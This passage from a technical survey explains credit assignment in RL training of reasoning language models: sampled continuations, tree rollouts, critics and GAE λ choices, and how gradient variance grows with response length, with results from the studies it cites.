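Guo and colleagues divide a response into segments that needn't match logical steps. For short responses, their software starts a new segment after every fifth token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, and samples nine continuations at each boundary. The response could easily have gone another way at these low-probability tokens, while a run of near-certain tokens can hardly change the value.

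With the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on GSM8K, this reached 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Kazemnejad and colleagues reported for VinePPO, and spent less time sampling. Placing a boundary after every two uncertain tokens worked only slightly better than after every five, and placing one after every hundred worked much worse. Assigning credit to each token may therefore be unnecessary if the segments are reasonably short.

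The method also updates only on the uncertain tokens within a segment. When Guo and colleagues added the same filter to GRPO, its accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6% without any continuations. The sampled values add 9.3 points when neither method uses the filter (55.0% against 45.7%), but only 3.1 points when both do. On this one model and set of problems, the filter delivered much of the benefit of better credit assignment with almost no extra computation.

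### Trees that reuse the samples

VinePPO discards its continuations after scoring them, while tree-based methods train on them. In Guo and colleagues' version for longer responses, the model writes six openings of 600 tokens each to one prompt, continues each opening in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of the resulting 36 prefixes in six ways. This produces 216 complete responses, many of which share their early text.

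A complete response has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and any earlier segment has the average value of the segments that continue it. A segment's credit is its value minus the average value of all six segments that started from the same prefix. For example, if four of six endings from one prefix are correct, each correct ending gets 1 − 0.67 = +0.33 and each wrong one gets −0.67. The first segments have the least certain outcomes, and each of their values is estimated from 36 complete responses.

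With responses of 10,000 tokens, such a tree would take about 1.9 million tokens to generate. That is less than half of what VinePPO needs to assign credit within one response, and it yields 216 responses to train on, at about 8,900 tokens each instead of the 10,000 needed to sample them separately. The tree therefore improves credit assignment without extra sampling, but the credit is coarse. Only the first 1,200 tokens have intermediate values, and the last 8,800 tokens of each response share one credit. Adding layers quickly becomes impractical, because each one multiplies the number of responses by six. All 216 responses also concern the same problem, so Guo and colleagues spread them over eight iterations to keep the model from overfitting to a few questions.

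They tested the tree on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with training responses of up to 2,000 and later 4,000 tokens. On 500 problems from MATH, its advantage over GRPO depended on how much room the model had to answer:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
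| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The lead shrinks from nearly 12 points to less than one. On the 2024 AIME with the 32,000-token limit, both methods scored 33.3%. The tree seems to have helped the model mainly to reach its answers in fewer tokens, which is useful, but it hardly increased the number of problems the model could solve. The researchers lacked the computing power to train on longer responses, where the difference might be larger.

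Many methods now use tree sampling. According to *CATPO* (2026), TreeRPO was the first to build trees during training and pass rewards back from the ends of the branches. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) also lists TreeRL, which branches where the model is uncertain about the next token; TreePO, which focuses on reusing computation for shared text; and LATR, which cuts off branches that repeat the same idea. *TreeAdv* (2026) uses the tree to redistribute the credit that GRPO would assign, and reports better results on long mathematical problems, with shorter responses, for the same amount of sampling.

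### One restart near the end

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, by Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), goes furthest in reducing the number of restarts. It cuts each response once, after 90% of its reasoning, and samples eight continuations. Their average reward replaces the original response's reward, and GRPO then proceeds as usual. Each continuation is about a tenth as long as the original reasoning, plus a written answer, so the eight together roughly double the compute needed for sampling.

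This is still shared credit, but with less of the luck of the ending. For tokens before the cut, a fresh ending has the same expected reward as the original one, so the average credit doesn't change, while averaging eight endings cuts the variance that comes from the ending to an eighth. (A cap on the length of the continuations, which keeps costs down, can disturb this slightly.)

Responses often reach the correct answer by luck at the end. When the team restarted short, correct responses to hard problems from the 90% point, only 74% of the new endings were correct on average, so some of the original answers were evidently guesses.

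The new reward doesn't depend on the tokens after the cut, so on average the model learns nothing about them from it. Another rule does affect the ending. If a response with a wrong answer earns positive credit because most of its continuations succeeded, the software trains on one of the correct continuations instead. The researchers found that this helped.

They trained two 30-billion-parameter models on mathematics, with 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per update. The models often write more than 20,000 tokens for an AIME problem. NVIDIA's Nemotron model started at 89.6% on the 2026 AIME and reached 91.5% with GRPO and 95.4% with the new method. Alibaba's Qwen3 started at 87.1% and reached 89.0% with GRPO and 90.0% with the new method. In tests on mathematics and code, the new method reached its best results after 16 to 30 updates and GRPO after 30 to 45, which offsets some of the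 new method's extra computation.

Giving GRPO more samples did little or nothing to improve its results. The researchers gave it 128 responses per prompt, the same as the number of continuations, which took eight times the usual compute per update. Nemotron then scored 91.9% and Qwen3 87.5%. The comparison calls for some caution because an AIME has only 30 problems, so a lead of 3.9 points amounts to little more than one problem. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its scores on the same tests, which inflates every method's scores.

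Moving the cut from 50% to 75% lowered the score on the 2026 AIME only slightly, from 94.8% to 93.8%. Cutting at 25% or earlier made the model worse than it was before training. With a cut at 0%, the continuations start from the bare prompt, so differences between the responses' rewards are pure chance. At 99%, the reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the new endings nearly always agree with the old one, and the score fell to 90.6%. Using two continuations instead of eight still gave 94.6%, which is further evidence that a small $K$ can be enough.

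### Restarting from text

All these methods assume that a restarted model is in the same state as when it first wrote the prefix. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache. VinePPO gives the model the prefix again, and the model recomputes them.

In exact arithmetic, the results would be identical, because the stored results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, not on when the model computes them (*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, 2026). *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) compared the two ways of continuing on six models, always choosing the most probable token, and each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways.

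Real processors round their numbers, however, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with how the software groups its work. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the texts then diverge. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this affects credit. The experiment chose tokens where the model had given two options similar probabilities, sampled continuations after each option, and took the difference in success rates as the token's credit. Matteson ran everything three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored cache, with the second run as a control, and once from the text.

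The main test used GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model and four continuations per option. The sign of the credit differed between the first run and the control run in 15.1% of the cases where at least one of them gave a nonzero credit. For the run from text, the figure was 33.8%. Across six set-ups with three models, restarting from text raised the rate of sign differences by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these differences were between zero and a small credit, and only 3.9% of the cases in the main test changed between positive and negative. All the differences disappeared when Matteson switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order.

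For VinePPO this is a minor problem. The errors add noise, but Matteson found no sign of bias in either direction. Because the random seeds were fixed, much of the disagreement probably reflects continuations that took a different random path, which VinePPO's continuations do anyway. The problem is more serious for researchers who use such estimates to identify individual "critical" tokens. In the main test, 68% of all tokens selected from text or from the cache appeared in both sets, compared with 84% for the two cache runs.

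Restarting is harder when the model acts on the world outside its text. Zhang distinguishes between feeding the text back in, resuming the model's stored state, and restoring its environment. Restarting a mathematical solution requires only one of the first two. If an agent has edited files or changed a database, the software must also restore them to their state at that step before it can sample any continuations.

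## The case for training a critic

Sampling continuations gives accurate values, but on long chains it can take hundreds of tokens of extra text for every token the model trains on. A critic needs no extra text. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number instead of a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It processes a finished response once and predicts a value, $\hat V(s_t)$, for every prefix. Training then moves these predictions closer to the rewards the responses received. Because the critic can learn from similar situations across thousands of prompts, one response per prompt is enough for an update.

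The simplest way to use a critic is as a baseline that changes from token to token, so that each token gets the credit $R-\hat V(s_t)$. In the earlier example of a nearly solved problem, the value is 0.95 and the next step doesn't change it. Shared credit gives that step +0.6 or −0.4. With an exact critic, the step gets +0.05 in the 95% of cases that succeed and −0.95 in the rest. The mean squared credit, which determines how much noise such a step adds to the update, falls from 0.35 to 0.05. The critic makes no difference at the first step of the running example, though, because the prompt's value was already the baseline.

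### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO can also let the critic's later predictions stand in for the final reward. It does this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used to teach simulated robots to walk. GAE starts from the change in predicted value at each token,

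$$\delta_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

with the actual reward in place of the next value at the last token. A token's credit is its own change plus all the later ones, each shrunk by a further factor of λ:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R-\hat V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. At λ = 0, a token's credit is its own change in predicted value. If the critic is exact, the good first step gets +0.2 every time.

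Values of λ between 0 and 1 can also remove a lot of noise. With an exact critic, the changes in its estimate at different tokens are uncorrelated, so the variance of the credit is the sum of their variances, each times its squared weight. At λ = 0.95, the squared weights add up to about 10 however long the response is, while at λ = 1 they add up to the number of tokens left. If all the changes in a 10,000-token response had similar variances, the variance of the first token's credit would be about a thousand times smaller at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1.

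The drawback is that λ also shrinks the weight of the final reward, which is $\lambda^n$ in the credit of a token $n$ tokens earlier. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is 0.6% for a token 100 tokens before the reward and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for one 1,000 tokens before it. An early token's credit therefore depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

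### PPO's collapse on long chains

The usual setting of λ = 0.95 in generalized advantage estimation comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examines how this setting affects a model that reasons at length and gets one reward at the end. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. Because the answer checker ignores length, the researchers looked for the cause in the credit assigned to each token, and found that the earlier a token came in the response, the more its credit was biased upward.

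The researchers traced this problem to the way developers usually initialize the critic, as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's predictions rise as the response goes on. GAE treats each rise as progress. If the predictions rose by 0.001 per token, nearly every token would get an advantage of about +0.02 at λ = 0.95, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers' remedy is value pretraining, which takes place before the main training. They keep the language model fixed, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the rewards until its predictions settle.

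PPO normally uses the same λ to compute the critic's training targets as it does to compute advantages. When λ is 0.95, almost none of the final reward reaches the targets for early prefixes, so the critic learns its early predictions mostly from its own later ones. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic, which makes the actual reward the target at every prefix, and kept a lower λ for the language model. They call PPO with both changes VC-PPO.

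They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and tested it on AIME problems:

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the language model | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | none | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.4% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The length of the pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of the main training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% with 100, but only 25.1% with 150, perhaps because the critic had begun to overfit.

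With λ at 0.95, the final reward contributed almost nothing to the credit for early tokens, yet the model learned well. The critic must have learned something useful about which tokens help. In DeepSeek's comparison of PPO with GRPO, too, the low λ may have done much of its harm by impairing the critic's own training.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same group at ByteDance, made it depend on length. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, a rough measure of how many tokens ahead GAE looks. Setting this equal to a fixed share α of the response's length $\ell$ gives

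$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha\,\ell}$$

With the chosen α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, which gives GAE a horizon of about 50 and 500 tokens respectively. Whatever the length, the final reward has a weight of about 14% in the advantage estimate for a token with a tenth of the response still to come. For the first token, the weight is close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or about 2 in a billion, so the early part of a response still depends on the critic.

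VAPO combines this λ with value pretraining, a separate λ for the critic and four other changes. The researchers removed one change at a time and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33% |
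| VAPO without the length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |

The critic accounts for only part of VAPO's lead over DAPO. VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses, and dropping this step lowers its score by 6 points. It still samples 16 responses per prompt, and sampling only one lowers the score by 5. Other teams have had less success with VAPO. It scored slightly below GRPO in later tests on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and it collapsed during training in another team's work.

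### Making critics stable

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, used a deliberately easy test to look for the causes of such failures. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should bring the average reward close to 1. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, even at λ = 1.

The first source of instability was PPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Because this limit is a ratio, common tokens' probabilities can change a lot while rare tokens' probabilities can barely change. Qi and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the absolute change in probability. Training then became stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99, so they used 0.99 as a stress test for further changes.

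They next restricted the critic's output to the range of possible rewards. A value is a probability of success, but the usual output layer can produce any number, and in the test it often went below 0 or above 1. Passing the raw output $z$ through an arctangent keeps it in range:

$$\hat V=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan(z)$$

Like Yuan and colleagues, they trained the critic on actual final rewards. With bootstrapped targets, the critic appeared to explain nearly all the variation in its targets while training was still unstable. Those targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so matching them was easy and showed little about its accuracy.

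Another change was to stop normalizing the advantage estimates. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from each estimate and divide by the batch standard deviation. When a model has nearly mastered its training problems, the true advantages are small, so the updates should shrink. But dividing by the standard deviation scales the remaining noise up to full size, and subtracting the mean can turn a small positive estimate negative.

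With these changes, the model learned the training problems fastest at a fixed λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME soon declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning. VAPO's length-adaptive formula with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

Qi and colleagues then trained the same model on about 40,000 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. Their critic-based method sampled one response per prompt, while Dr. GRPO sampled 16, with the same total number of responses. All the methods used the new limit on updates. The critic-based method did better than Dr. GRPO both in training and on the 2025 AIME. In tests on two 30-billion-parameter models, it beat Dr. GRPO on one and matched it on the other. The researchers acknowledge that matching the number of responses doesn't account for the computation and memory the critic needs.

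Using one response per prompt avoids a delay when response lengths vary widely. A group of responses can't enter training until the slowest is finished, and by then the model may have changed. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train on each response as it arrives. To keep the critic accurate, they update it twice for every update of the language model, pretrain it on more data, and freeze its attention layers, where they found most of the instability. They use α = 1.5.

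With a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, the critic-based method scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME, against 93.5% for GRPO with the same limit on updates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO. A version that replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards did markedly worse than the full method. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method in its training.

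For models that use tools, Hou and colleagues also changed GAE itself. These models' responses include tool output that the model didn't write, so the modified GAE skips that output and compares the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next.

### Predicting how the value changes

A critic can be stable and still give the wrong steps credit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a critic's predictions rise and fall with the true values, which they estimated by sampling 128 continuations at each of nine points in a response. A standard PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. When the model wrongly concluded in one response that an equation had only one solution, its chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by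 4. The finding fits the VinePPO study, where a critic could barely pick the best of five next steps.

Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO, uses Bayes' rule. Each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed, and it changes the log-odds of success by

$$\operatorname{logit}V(s_{t+1})-\operatorname{logit}V(s_t)=\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{P(y_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}$$

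where $\operatorname{logit}V=\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. In the running example, the good first step appears in 75% of successful responses and a third of failed ones. The ratio is 2.25, and multiplying the initial odds of 2 to 3 by 2.25 gives 3 to 2, a value of 0.6.

Because these changes add up, the new critic outputs one number per token, keeps a running sum, and converts it into a probability. It learns from final outcomes alone and needs no extra samples. With eight responses per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with this critic averaged 45.9% on a set of math tests, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 38.5% for GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6%, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. The gains over PPO were similar or larger with one response per prompt.

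It is less clear that better tracking explains these gains. When the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only the critics, the new design got the direction of changes right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss function. Even for the more clear-cut changes, it was right only 53.9% of the time. The new critic's predictions were also closer to the true values throughout the response, which makes it a better baseline and may matter more than tracking. The researchers report that its credit had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at λ = 1. But at that setting, any prediction between 0 and 1 gives positive credit to correct responses and negative credit to wrong ones, so part of the improvement may come from keeping predictions in that range, as Qi and colleagues do.

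### One prediction per prompt

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a token-level critic distinguished correct from incorrect responses only near the end, when the response had almost reached the answer. Their sequence-level PPO therefore uses a critic that predicts the success rate from the prompt alone, and every token gets the same credit, $R-\hat V(x)$. Because this learned baseline replaces a group average, the method needs only one response per prompt.

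On five sets of mathematical problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1% with this method, 57.4% with GRPO at eight responses per prompt and 56.4% with standard PPO. With a critic of only 1.5 billion parameters, the method did just as well, at 58.6%, and used less memory. The method reportedly reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster.

The critic's predictions were rough. Their correlation with the prompts' measured success rates was 0.64, and the critic gave a value of about 0.5 even to prompts with success rates near zero. A rough baseline is enough here because its errors add noise but no bias. The method removes the need to sample a group, but each step's credit still includes random variation from all the later steps.

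### Giving the critic the answer

The critic has no role after training, so it can use information that the language model will never have, such as a reference answer. Without a reference answer, a critic must in effect solve the problem itself to judge a half-finished solution.

According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), hidden information used by the critic adds no bias if, given the prefix, it is independent of the token that the model picks next. The critic's prediction then contributes zero to the policy gradient on average, like any other baseline.

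A reference answer meets the condition because it exists before the model writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it because the model samples them separately. Later tokens of the same response and its final reward do not. For example, a critic that received the final reward could predict it perfectly, so the credit $R-\hat V$ would always be zero and the model would learn nothing.

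In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for systems that observe only part of their surroundings, such as a robot that has extra camera views during training. When the values are exact, any additional signal about the true state leaves the average update unchanged. They add that the signal doesn't necessarily make the value easier to learn.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested giving the critic extra information on a 4-billion-parameter model with λ = 1, so the information could help only by reducing noise. The informed critic improved on an ordinary critic in all four experiments. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the informed critic received the solved grid and an ordinary critic did worse than a group average. In a task about predicting what programs do, the informed critic received the three other responses to the same prompt with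 their rewards, and it also beat both the ordinary critic and the group average.

Qi and colleagues had more mixed results. In their small test, giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning, but accuracy on new problems also peaked and declined sooner. With 40,000 problems, doing so improved both training and test results. On open-ended tasks that another model graded against a list of criteria, giving the critic those criteria made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the language model.

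A critic also needs time to become accurate, and its early mistakes can hold the model back. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore tried a mixed baseline called TETHER:

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,\bar r_{\text{others}}+\rho\,\hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other responses in the group. The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the software sets it to the value that would have best predicted the rewards. The new weight is used only on the next batch, so the baseline never depends on the rewards it is subtracted from. The mixture beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, though on Sudoku it did worse than the group average.

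### Errors that more samples don't remove

The main objection to critics is that bootstrapping from them can bias the update. At λ = 1, a bad critic only adds noise. At any lower λ, its predictions for later prefixes enter the credit, and they don't cancel because they depend on which token the model picked. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Yuan and colleagues argue that any critic can supply the predictions without adding bias, but their derivation shows only that the prediction for the current prefix drops out. The later predictions remain, and they are harmless only if they are accurate enough.

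A critic's errors do no harm if they are the same for every option. A critic that overestimates the value by 0.1 after both the good and the bad first step still gets the difference between them right, and only the difference affects the average update. Mistakes in comparing options do harm, and standard critics were weakest at these comparisons in the tests.

Suppose the critic correctly gives the prompt a value of 0.4, but predicts 0.35 after the good step and 0.45 after the bad one, and keeps to those predictions until the answer arrives. If the final reward has weight $w$ in the first step's credit, the good step gets on average

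$$-0.05+0.25\,w$$

and the bad step gets the opposite. Unless $w$ is above 0.2, training makes the good step less likely, however many responses it uses. At λ = 0.95, that requires the answer to come within 31 tokens. The table applies the formula to a response of 8,192 tokens, treating the first step as a single token:

| Setting | Weight of the final reward | Average credit of the good step |
|---|---|---|
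| λ = 0.95 (Yuan and colleagues) | effectively 0 | −0.05 |
| α = 0.05 (*VAPO*) | 2 in a billion | −0.05 |
| α = 0.4 (Qi and colleagues) | 8% | −0.03 |
| λ = 0.999888 (Venkatraman and colleagues) | 40% | +0.05 |
| α = 1.5 (Hou and colleagues) | 51% | +0.08 |
| λ = 1 | 100% | +0.20 |

This is close to a worst case, since a real critic is wrong about only some steps and often corrects itself before the end. Wei and colleagues measure the overall effect by what they call alignment, the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average update and the true gradient. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic can lower the alignment, and a larger batch can't restore it.

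Even so, accepting a little bias can work better than avoiding it entirely. Yuan and colleagues got 41.9% at λ = 0.99 and 29.4% at λ = 1, and Qi and colleagues also found λ = 1 slower than their length-adaptive setting. Venkatraman and colleagues chose λ = 0.999888 so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would keep 40% of the final reward. This clearly improved results over λ = 1 on a collection of reasoning puzzles, with and without the reference answer. They note that many earlier studies, including DeepSeek's, compared λ = 1 only with values so low that the final reward had little effect, and so missed the narrow range just below 1.

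## How fast the noise grows with length

Critics and fresh continuations are worth using only if they remove a lot of noise. Updates are noisier for long responses than for short ones, but researchers have disagreed about how much. A response ten times as long has ten times the variance if variance grows in proportion to length, and a hundred times if it grows with the square of the length. For a single final reward, a short proof rules out quadratic growth. But the useful part of the update may also change with length, and nobody has yet settled how.

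### A limit on the variance

Write $u_t$ for token $t$'s term in the update, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, so that the update from one response is $\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t$.

Take two positions, $i$ before $j$. By the time the model picks token $j$, the prefix has already fixed $u_i$. The average of $u_j$ over all possible next tokens is zero, by the same identity that makes baselines harmless. Therefore

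$$\mathbb E[u_i\cdot u_j]=\mathbb E\big[u_i\cdot\mathbb E[u_j\mid s_j]\big]=0$$

The terms are uncorrelated, even though each token depends on the ones before it. When we square the sum, all the cross products vanish on average and only the $T$ squares remain. If no term is larger than some constant $C$, the squares add up to at most $C^2T$. The reward and the baseline both lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying by $R-b$ cannot make the sum larger:

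$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)\le\mathbb E\lVert\hat g\rVert^2\le\mathbb E\Big\lVert\sum_{t}u_t\Big\rVert^2\le C^2\,T$$

The variance therefore grows at most in proportion to length. If responses differ in length, $T$ is their average length. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can push the credit above 1, to as much as 3.87 in a group of sixteen. This raises the limit on the variance by a factor of 15, regardless of length.

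*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gave an early version of this argument. It derived nearly linear growth by assuming that the reward is only weakly correlated with any individual action. An upper limit requires only that the reward be bounded.

### The claim of quadratic growth

In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the research scientist Eric Jang said that the variance grows with the square of the number of steps because one model chooses all the actions. He suggested that language-model training avoids the problem by treating a whole response as a single action, but said he wasn't confident about this.

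Jang (2026) corrected himself that May in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, pointing out that treating a response as one action or many makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end. If the response is one action, its update is the reward $R$ times the gradient of its log-probability, which is the sum of the gradients of each token's log-probability. If each token is an action, its gradient is multiplied by the sum of the rewards that arrive after it. The only such reward is $R$, so the two formulas are identical.

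The correction still gives quadratic growth as the worst case. With $Z_t=(R-b)\,u_t$ for a token's term after the reward has multiplied it, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\sum_{t}\operatorname{Var}(Z_t)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)$$

*COPC* (2026) proves the same formula for responses of random length. The formula contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so 10,000 tokens give almost 50 million covariances. If these were all positive and equally large, the total would grow with $T^2$.

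The covariances can be positive because the reward depends on all the tokens together. But the linear limit applies to the whole sum, including the covariances, so the average covariance is at most $C^2/(T-1)$, which shrinks as the response gets longer. Jang's worst case therefore cannot persist as length increases if the final reward is bounded.

In a toy example, the variance instead grows faster than the length at first, then falls. The model writes $T$ tokens, each a plus or a minus with even odds, and one parameter sets the log-odds for all of them. Each plus adds ½ to the sum and each minus subtracts ½. The response passes only if every token is a plus, and the baseline equals the success rate. With two tokens, multiplying the terms by the reward minus the baseline raises their correlation from 0 to 0.5. The variance is 0.09 for two tokens, 0.19 for three and 0.21 for four. By ten tokens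 it has fallen to 0.02, because success becomes rarer with every token.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026), which studies training on human preferences, assumes that the token terms have non-negative correlations. It concludes that the expected squared size of the update grows with length, but doesn't derive a rate.

Quadratic growth does occur when rewards accumulate at every step. Suppose each step brings a random reward with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, unrelated to the tokens. The total reward then has a variance of $T\sigma^2$, and giving that total to every token makes the variance of the update as large as

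$$T\sigma^2\times C^2T=\sigma^2C^2\,T^2$$

Crediting each token only with the rewards that come after it replaces $T^2$ with $T(T+1)/2$, which is about half as large but still quadratic. Jang's distinction matters in this case because treating the response as one action adds the earlier rewards to each token's credit as pure noise. If developers scale the step rewards so that their total stays between 0 and 1, the linear limit applies again.

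### Gradients measured on a language model

In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one math question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, computed the gradient for each response, and measured each gradient's squared distance from the average gradient. In the attention weights of the last layer, that distance rose roughly in proportion to the response's length. They found the same pattern with other questions and in a middle layer.

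This pattern agrees with the linear limit, but it comes from comparing longer and shorter responses to the same question, so it doesn't show how the variance changes when a harder problem requires a longer response. A response's distance from the average also depends on its credit, so the pattern could partly reflect differences in how often long and short responses succeed.

The researchers used their finding to change how much each response counts. GRPO originally divides each response's update by its length, while Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. VL Norm borrows a standard rule from statistics: when several measurements of the same quantity have different variances, weight each one by the inverse of its variance. For response lengths $L_1,\dots,L_G$ and a constant $M$, the weights are

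$$x_i=\frac1M\,\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}$$

At α = 1, the weights are inversely proportional to length, and at α = 0 they are equal, as in Dr. GRPO. For two responses of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, α = 1 gives shares of 80% and 20%. If the variance is proportional to length, the combined update has 36% less variance than with equal shares. The noise relative to the average update is the same as with GRPO's division by length, but the updates don't shrink as responses get longer.

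The statistical rule requires all the measurements to be of the same quantity, so He, Luo and colleagues assume that long and short responses have the same average gradient. Suppose instead that half the responses are short, half are long, and only the long ones check their work. The model can then learn about checking only from the long responses, and VL Norm cuts their share from 50% to 20%. This is a bias, because more samples would not correct it. He, Luo and colleagues note that longer responses sometimes carry richer learning signals, and on mathematics they got better results with α = 0.75 than with α = 1.

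On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.7% with VL Norm and 81.1% with GRPO's weighting. A 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with VL Norm (82.1%) than with GRPO's weighting (82.7%). In three mathematics settings, VL Norm beat the best alternative by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The researchers picked the best version of each model by its test scores, so the smallest leads are weak evidence that VL Norm is better.

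### The Optimal Token Baseline

Length is only a rough guide to how noisy a response is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that responses of the same length differed widely in what they call energy, the squared size of the gradient terms. Within a group, a longer response could even have less energy than a shorter one. They therefore track the *realized energy* of each response up to token $t$:

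$$W_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

The baseline at position $t$ is the average reward of the group's $N$ responses, weighted by this energy:

$$\hat B_t=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}R^{(i)}\,W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_t^{(i)}}$$

A response with large gradient terms adds more variance for the same credit, so moving the baseline closer to that response's reward can reduce the total variance. Suppose one of four responses is correct and has an energy of 30, while the three wrong ones have 10 each. Using the ordinary mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline gives credits of +0.75 and −0.25. Weighting the mean by energy raises the baseline to 0.5 and gives credits of +0.5 and −0.5. The sum of energy times squared credit, which the method is designed to minimize, falls from 18.75 to 15.

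Computing the true energy would take a separate backward pass through the network for every token. The researchers replace it with a proxy that needs only the probabilities the model has already computed:

$$\hat w_t=1-2\,\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$$

Here $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The energy is the squared size of the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, choosing the likely one has an energy of 0.0002 and choosing the unlikely one has an energy of 1.96. If both have probability 50%, the energy is 0.5 either way.

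Averaged over tokens sampled from the model, the proxy equals $1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2$, which is about 0.02 for the lopsided choice and 0.5 for the even one. By this measure, 10,000 nearly certain tokens have a total energy of about 200, less than the 500 for 1,000 even choices. The noise therefore depends more on the number of uncertain tokens in a response than on its total length.

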